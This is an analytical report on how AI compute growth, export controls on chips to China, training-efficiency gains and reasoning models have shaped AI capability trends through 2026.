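1. Nobody knows how much money much larger AI systems will earn. An investor who paid for a thousandfold expansion at once could lose hundreds of billions of dollars, so investors prefer to expand perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns.
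2. To see the returns, they have to wait until the chips are running and customers are paying for the product.
3. The wait gets about a year longer with every tenfold increase in compute.
4. Each round of investment therefore starts later after the previous one, and growth slows.

OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. The delay is that long, for a less than hundredfold increase, because the extra waiting accumulates over successive rounds. They were not wholly consistent about the amount of extra waiting, since another passage gives eight months per tenfold increase as the central estimate and four months as possible. They added that training runs could keep growing fivefold a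 year for another year or two if developers devoted more of their chips to training.

Spending has not slowed yet in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of that increase reflects higher prices, since the hourly price of renting a chip has risen by about 30%. But outside forecasters also expect OpenAI's data centres to grow from 1.9 gigawatts to 5 or 6 over the year. The largest cloud companies invested $156 billion in the first quarter, almost exactly as Epoch AI had projected from the earlier trend. This puts them on course for $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Some construction is also ahead of earlier forecasts. Edelman and Ho expected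 Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to be more than twice the size of today's largest by January 2028.

The second step in the argument is the weak one. A long lead time doesn't slow growth by itself, because a company that orders four years ahead can still open a larger data centre every year. Growth slows only if investors refuse to fund the next data centre until they have seen the returns from the last. In 2026 they could judge demand sooner, from sales of products that ran on existing chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. Investors may wait longer before committing once an expansion requires new chip factories, but nobody has yet attempted one of that size for a single developer.

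### How much of the world's compute the leading developers use

Leading developers have also grown quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. About 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably over a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's total, but their leading AI laboratories used perhaps half of that. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements, generating video and running smaller developers' models.

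OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's grew threefold in 2025. If both companies grow fourfold a year and the world threefold, a 20% share would rise to 36% after two years and 84% after five. These estimates are tentative, partly because nobody knows how long chips go unused after they are sold, but starting from 15% would delay reaching 84% by only a year.

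Once AI developers use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth a year would then require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even as computing gets cheaper. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $16 trillion in 2031, about a seventh of today's world output. That could happen only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

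While a developer can get more chips by outbidding other users, its main limit is how much it can pay. Once there are no other users left to outbid, the main limit is how many chips the factories make. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for long after that point.

### What a slowdown in compute would do to capabilities

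METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task, in human expert time, that an AI system completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model of what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. It has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

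Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. In the second equation, methods improve faster with more experiments (λ) and more slowly as good ideas get harder to find (β).

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so A must end up growing λ/β times as fast as E. If experimental and training compute both grow at a rate g, then

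growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95. Since both are constants, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

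This is a quantitative version of Barnett's claim that hardware drives algorithms, and much of the result depends on it. If methods improved at the same rate however much compute researchers had, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about a quarter instead of a half.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same methods but differ in training compute. If F is a power law, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and training text. The lines flattened slightly at the top. These results support the first equation reasonably well, but they can't show that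 experiments drive better methods, because methods didn't change within either family. Historical trends can't show this either, because research staff and budgets grew along with compute, and any of the three could appear to have caused the progress.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in September 2025, which follow the earlier trend until about 2028 and then slow down. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% of the time seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, as the flattening lines suggest, even 50% reliability on week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

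Adding human researchers to the second equation makes little difference. With them included, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues weight researchers about twice as heavily as experimental compute, but OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year.

AI systems that do research could make a much larger difference, but the forecast explicitly excludes that case, so it is best read as an estimate for a world where people still do most of the research. By the same extended equation, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the time horizon on trend. No company can hire people that fast, but it might be able to add AI researchers at that rate, although they would need chips too.

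### Chinese developers: the same papers, fewer chips

The United States' restriction of chip sales to China is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of compute. Chinese developers read the same papers as American developers and publish many of their own, so the two groups differ much more in their access to chips than in their knowledge of published methods.

The US restrictions on chip exports began in October 2022 and have grown "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia first responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which it could sell in China until the rules tightened in late 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it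 would not enforce the system.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Training took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. On many tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general model. DeepSeek saved compute by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token and doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Its engineers also scheduled the traffic between chips so that the H800's slow links rarely delayed training.

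V3 was impressive but not far from the existing trend in training efficiency, though many people took it as proof that ingenuity can replace chips. Outsiders usually estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If efficiency improves threefold a year, matching GPT-4 21 months later should take about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 and was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend. The $5.6 million cost covers only the final training run.

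V3 also provides little evidence about the effects of a severe chip shortage. Epoch AI notes that a run of about 10^24 FLOP needs only around 1,000 H100s for two months, which a developer can rent almost immediately. DeepSeek had about 2,000 H800s for the run. The restrictions on chips matter more for larger runs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money.

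Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside. They put the capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

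That gap is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when Hyperion should have 3.7 million, or 26 times as many. Horinger's capital cost of $6.4 billion is also high for its capacity, at about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $50,000 at the Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses.

Huawei's main bottleneck is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this will fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production increases. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period, so it would still be about 100 times ahead in total computing power. Software is also an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes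 the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers have begun to use Chinese chips for some training runs.

Given these handicaps, Chinese developers are surprisingly close behind. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity they trail by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If Chinese developers had the same methods but a fourteenth of the training compute, they would be about a year behind, because effective compute grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from compute times threefold from efficiency).

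The real lag is shorter partly because China had access to many more chips than Horinger suggests. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the overseas compute that China can use remotely at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, twelve times Horinger's figure. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the rules. The four-month lag therefore resulted from a partial restriction, and a complete one would probably have caused a longer delay.

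### The rule of November 2026

The United States has now restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips overseas. The US Commerce Department's export-control office says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026) puts it at 330 of the newer B200s.

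With 750 chips, DeepSeek-V3's training run would have taken about five months, and the next Chinese models are several times larger. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting one customer's training run among them. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

A week later, Reuters reported the first effects in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), published by The Business Times and citing unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses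 all its overseas compute.

Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips. KIberblick cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) reports that the company has cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, and that Kimi K4 may not appear until the middle of 2027. At its usual pace, Moonshot would have released a major model in January.

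This is the most direct estimate available of how much later a model would arrive with less compute. Moonshot would keep the same methods but lose chips, and the release would slip by about six months. Simple arithmetic also predicts a doubled interval if Moonshot loses half its compute and K4 needs as much as K3 did. But the estimate is a forecast from people who may want to influence the rule, and Moonshot is already renting more chips in Europe and planning talks about training on Chinese ones. Other companies report similar trouble, including Tencent, which said in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

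The delay to GLM-5.5 is weaker evidence about chips. Z.ai was already behind schedule when the rule took effect, and one of Reuters' sources attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder. If GLM-5.5 arrives in 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the delay came from the rule and how much from the safeguards. The same problem affects K4. 陳 reports that Moonshot also finds it harder to get data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and has turned to Google's and Meta's.

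Distillation also complicates the comparison between American and Chinese developers before the rule. Training a strong model takes a great deal of compute, and a developer who trains on that model's answers gets some of the benefit without owning the chips. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that looked like distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies responsible. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation, crediting original changes to the model's design. If Anthropic is right, Chinese developers stayed within four months of the leaders partly because they were learning from models trained on American chips.

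## 2024 to 2026: where gains in training efficiency come from

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute can match the rival's model about two years later, or one year later if it improves tenfold. Published estimates cover this range and go well beyond it, partly because nobody can observe efficiency directly.

### Efficiency as a residual

Researchers infer efficiency from the gains that extra compute doesn't explain. Economists measure productivity in much the same way. They work out how much additional output came from more workers and machines, and credit the rest to better technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the usual model for AI as

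C = A × T

where T is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods and C is capability, measured as effective compute. Suppose a new model used five times as much compute as an old one, but the old methods would have needed 30 times as much to match it. A has then risen sixfold. Since A is simply what remains, it includes better data, the benefit of distillation, and any error in the estimate of T.

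The simplest estimates of efficiency gains compare individual models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI estimates that this improvement amounts to a two- to fivefold efficiency gain per year, based on how MMLU scores vary with compute in other GPT models.

Other researchers fit one equation to the losses of many models at once. Anson Ho and colleagues did this with several hundred models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, which adds up to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

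Benchmarks are closer than loss to what users care about, but models soon reach the top score on each one, so no single benchmark covers many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Models that took both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so the scale can compare models that never took the same test.

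Estimates based on changes on this scale put the yearly gain in efficiency at sixfold with the main method, and at tenfold and twentyfold with two alternatives. Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold, including post-training.

| Estimate | Stages covered | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
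| Whitfill and colleagues | mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (across model families) |
| Epoch AI's 2026 review | all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

### Why the ranges are so wide

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so researchers often have only a handful of models to compare at any one level of capability. Estimates of efficiency gains based on so few models can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

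The 2024 study also assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time, which is clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, a statistical model can't easily separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate too high or too low, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

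Post-training is the largest omission. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models improved as much on science and mathematics questions as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. But there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a yearly trend. Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress, because developers train their models on material that resembles the tests.

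Epoch AI still thinks that training efficiency improves several-fold a year, because different methods and individual comparisons all suggest it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of these estimates treat efficiency (A) as a single number that applies to both small and large training runs.

### Testing the inventions one by one

If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen nearly a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet both are Transformers with many of the same parts. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such large gains by testing algorithmic changes directly.

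They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss:

- A newer response function inside the network saved a factor of 1.17.
- A better way to mark word positions saved 1.44.
- Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it saved 1.87.
- The AdamW optimizer saved between 1.7 and 1.9 compared with plain gradient descent.
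- Changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%.

These gains don't multiply the way forecasters usually assume. When researchers replaced four parts together with older ones, the separate results predicted that efficiency would fall by a factor of about 3.5, but it fell by a factor of only 1.33. The older parts had worked well together, which the researchers compare to a Model T engine that would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

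Together, the tested changes explained less than a tenfold gain. Other studies suggested that the remaining changes, such as mixture-of-experts designs, added less than another tenfold. The combined gain would therefore be under 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier estimate.

The team then trained models of several sizes to see whether some changes help more in larger runs. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. At 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the same loss. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times as much. (The paper's 2026 revision gives 7.9 and 29.)

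The gap widens because the two designs have different scaling exponents. With ten times the compute, the Transformer's excess loss fell by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. A Transformer with the four older parts improved almost as fast as the modern one, which suggests that the later refinements had little effect on the scaling exponent.

Developers' switch from OpenAI's 2020 rule for splitting compute to the Chinchilla rule also mattered more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules give similar results at around 10^20 FLOP, but that the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed nearly tenfold at 2 × 10^23. However, they used the faulty Chinchilla constants, and with the corrected ones the saving at that scale is about fivefold. For Gopher, the saving was only twofold, because DeepMind had already used more text than the old rule advised.

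In an extrapolation to the largest runs of 2023, the changes explained a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency since 2012, which the revision lowers to 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together made training about 1,270 times more efficient, which is 88% of the revised gain on a logarithmic scale. The other changes contributed a factor of about 2.6.

### How one invention can look like many

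Plotting capability against training compute gives a rising line for each method. If a new method's line has the same slope as the old one, it lies a fixed distance to the left, and that distance is the compute it saves. If the new line is steeper, the saving grows as training compute increases.

Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the old method's compute at 10^20 FLOP and a hundredth at 10^23. Every developer adopts it, nobody invents anything else, and training runs grow from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP over the next five years. A researcher who still compares new models with the old method will find that efficiency improved another tenfold, or 58% a year. This looks like continued invention, even though developers only bought more chips.

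Gundlach and colleagues calculate that Transformers gain 63% a year in this way when the LSTM is the reference, but that the same series of models has a growth rate of zero when the reference is an ordinary Transformer. This dependence on the reference is a problem for forecasters who borrow a historical rate. Cotra's compute requirement assumed the methods of 2020, which already included the Transformer. Alexander corrected her forecast with a threefold rate similar to the 2024 estimate, so part of that rate may reflect the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, which developers had already abandoned.

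The experiment's main weakness is its small scale. The team had eight older graphics processors for three days, and their LSTM runs ended more than five orders of magnitude below the scale of the final estimate. If the measured difference between the two slopes is off by a quarter, the 3,360-fold total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The direction of the result seems more secure than its magnitude, since the gap grew about fourfold within the range they tested.

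They may also have missed some scale-dependent gains. They counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other a twentyfold saving at only 10^20 FLOP, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

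### Better data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, instead attributes nearly all of the performance gap between Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, to data. Qwen3 performs far better, though the two models have almost the same design and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on large amounts of computer-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of about a billion dollars a year.

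Millidge offered this as a judgement from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined model recipes from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

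The newest data and recipe together made training about 15 times more efficient over the six years, well below the 44 times that multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives. That is a 1.57-fold gain per year, about half the rate in the 2024 study.

Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for junk, but a large one can still learn from a great deal of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Their benchmarks also favoured datasets of ordinary web prose. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than the much smaller GPT-2 dataset. Many changes to model design are valuable because they keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that experiments with small models can't measure.

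Distillation can produce even larger apparent gains. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97% of the original's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the original model, which makes efficiency seem to have risen more than thirtyfold. Distillation helps developers who are behind catch up and makes models cheaper to serve, but it does much less to make the best models arrive sooner.

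Better data can't explain much of the 22,000-fold figure, because the 2024 study measured loss on standard texts, and better training data lowers that loss only slightly. The Transformer's steeper slope is a better explanation. Data probably explains more of the gain on benchmarks, including the recent improvements that came without much growth in training compute.

### Byrnes's accounting

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the headline rates are misleading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that changes to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes better data, longer context windows and reinforcement learning, which he considers important but treats separately.

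Byrnes has never trained a language model, and people who knew more about it objected to an earlier version of his essay. One of them listed more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach's team had not tested. A member of the team replied that those techniques came after the period they studied. Byrnes then raised his estimate from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10.

Byrnes also criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain. Amodei was describing the current rate, and had cited a much lower one, 1.68-fold a year, for 2020. But he also described a steady flow of improvements, some of them tenfold, and Byrnes can't find enough inventions to account for them.

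Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice, though this is a guess about how Amodei counts. Suppose a developer runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them lowers this to 40%. Its engineers then spend months getting back to 60%. They could fairly call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but an estimate that counts the new chips at 60% of their peak already includes it.

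As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could come from:

- cheaper hardware (6-fold)
- better learning methods (5-fold)
- better use of the chips (2.5-fold)
- better data (8-fold).

Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of FLOP needed. Together they account for a 40-fold reduction over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Byrnes chose these factors to fit the total, so they are weak evidence by themselves. But Patel and Han measured 1.57-fold on models of similar size or smaller, and Cunningham and colleagues put Gundlach's result at 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. If efficiency at the frontier is improving tenfold a year, most of that must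 come from things these small experiments left out, such as post-training, expert-written data and the effects of scale.

### Did labs find these methods because they were scaling?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the simple model C = A × T is wrong, and give an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them. With T = 100 and A = 10, capability is 10 × 100 = 1,000, and doubling A doubles it. Once A reaches 100, capability is 10,000, and further improvements in A add nothing without more compute. If AI works like this, even a brilliant research team will soon stop increasing capability unless it has bigger training runs.

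They also suggest why the past may give a false impression of that limit. Developers expected to have much more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would help in large runs. Nobody had much reason to look for methods that helped only at compute budgets far beyond their own, or any way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would concentrate on getting more from small runs, as university laboratories already do.

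The Chinchilla rule fits this argument well, because the rule it replaced cost developers little until their training runs became very large, and DeepMind found the error soon after it became expensive. The Transformer is a weaker example. Google researchers designed it for translation in 2017 and trained it in a few days on eight graphics processors, long before anyone planned a run of 10^23 FLOP.

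The source of efficiency gains matters for proposals to limit AI by treaty. One recent proposal would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, on the assumption that efficiency rises threefold a year and would soon undermine the cap. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, the cap alone would work better than this assumption implies. But it would work less well if researchers under the cap found better methods for small runs, and there is no good evidence on how many such methods exist.

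### Theory, know-how, data or compute

Very little of the measured gain came from a theory of learning. The Transformer worked well in trials, but no theory had predicted its steeper slope. The Chinchilla rule came from an empirical law. Muon arguably owes more to theory, but even Moonshot's generous estimate of a twofold saving is small compared with these gains.

Much of the efficiency gain described as algorithmic depends on increasing compute. According to Forethought, which uses figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 when measured at the growing scale of the largest runs. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have improved only 155-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the gain therefore depended on larger training runs, and most of the other half came from switching to the Transformer.

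Data accounts for about two thirds of the gain in Patel and Han's experiment, again on a logarithmic scale. Much of this is know-how, since engineers find good filters by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results, which also takes compute. Expert-written data depends more on money, and outsiders can't tell how much it has contributed to frontier models.

The Transformer is the best evidence that a single idea can change the pace. An LSTM would have needed about 850 times as much compute to match a Transformer in the largest runs of 2025, according to the first version's extrapolation. If compute grows fivefold a year, going without the Transformer would have meant a delay of about four years, compared with about one year for the Chinchilla rule with the corrected constants. The real delay would probably have been shorter, because others would have had many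 chances to find the same idea. Forethought points out that at today's scale even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so the idea would have become harder to miss as researchers got more compute.

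## Late 2024 to 2026: capabilities rise faster than training compute

By the end of 2024, some well-known researchers thought the field needed another idea as important as the Transformer. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and charged fifteen times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's o1, a cheaper model released two months earlier, scored 142.

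### What Sutskever and LeCun predicted

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet with Krizhevsky and later co-founded OpenAI, left the company in 2024 to start his own. He told Reuters that November that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that researchers were back in an "age of wonder and discovery". A month later he said the reason was that compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. He still expected progress to continue, and mentioned AI agents, computer-generated data and more computation per answer as possible next steps. In late 2025 he predicted a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

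Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more pessimistic about language models. He thought they lacked an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that training on more text would not provide these. In January 2025 he said that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use them as the central component of an AI system, which was almost the wording of a bet he had seen Vapnik lose.

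LeCun also argued mathematically that longer answers are less likely to be correct. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error, and the model can never recover from one, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 tries.

Sutskever's diagnosis has held up well. OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, as its figures later confirmed, and the next large gains came from scaling something other than pretraining. But the plateau ended in early 2026. It's too early to judge his forecast of a human-like learner.

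LeCun's five-year prediction has three years left, but so far the evidence is against it, since the leading developers still build their best systems around language models. His formula failed because it wrongly assumed that models can't recover from a mistake. Models can learn to notice a mistake and go back, so they now reach correct answers through many thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### How reasoning models work

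OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and reinforcement learning teaches it which chains work. OpenAI kept its method secret, but DeepSeek described its own in January 2025, when it released R1:

1. The developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a numerical answer or coding tasks with tests.
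2. The model writes sixteen solutions to each problem.
3. The program gives each solution a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Each solution gets the score (r − m)/s, where m is the average reward of the sixteen and s is their standard deviation.
5. A training step makes the tokens in solutions with positive scores more likely and those in the others less likely.

If four of the sixteen solutions are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all sixteen are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, because no solution did better than the others. The method therefore works only on a model that already succeeds some of the time.

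DeepSeek first tried this on V3's pretrained model without showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 16% to over 70%. During training, its solutions grew longer and it began to recheck its steps, although DeepSeek rewarded neither directly. The training behind R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly a twentieth as many as V3's pretraining.

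The other source of improvement is more computation per answer. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 100 times as much computation as writing a 100-token answer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with each multiplication of the computation used for training or answering. On AIME, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000.

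None of this lowers a model's pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's figures, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four, but both reasoning models scored higher. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

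### A faster trend

The best score on the Epoch AI index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up by about 40% from October 2024. The training compute of leading models did not begin to grow twice as fast in 2024, so extra compute can't explain the change by itself.

Reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration even though April is five months before o1-preview, because the method used to find the date could explain the gap. Suppose the trend rose from 8 points a year to 15 in September 2024, with a one-off jump of 3 points at the same time. Fitting two straight lines that have to meet would then place the change about five months too early, in April.

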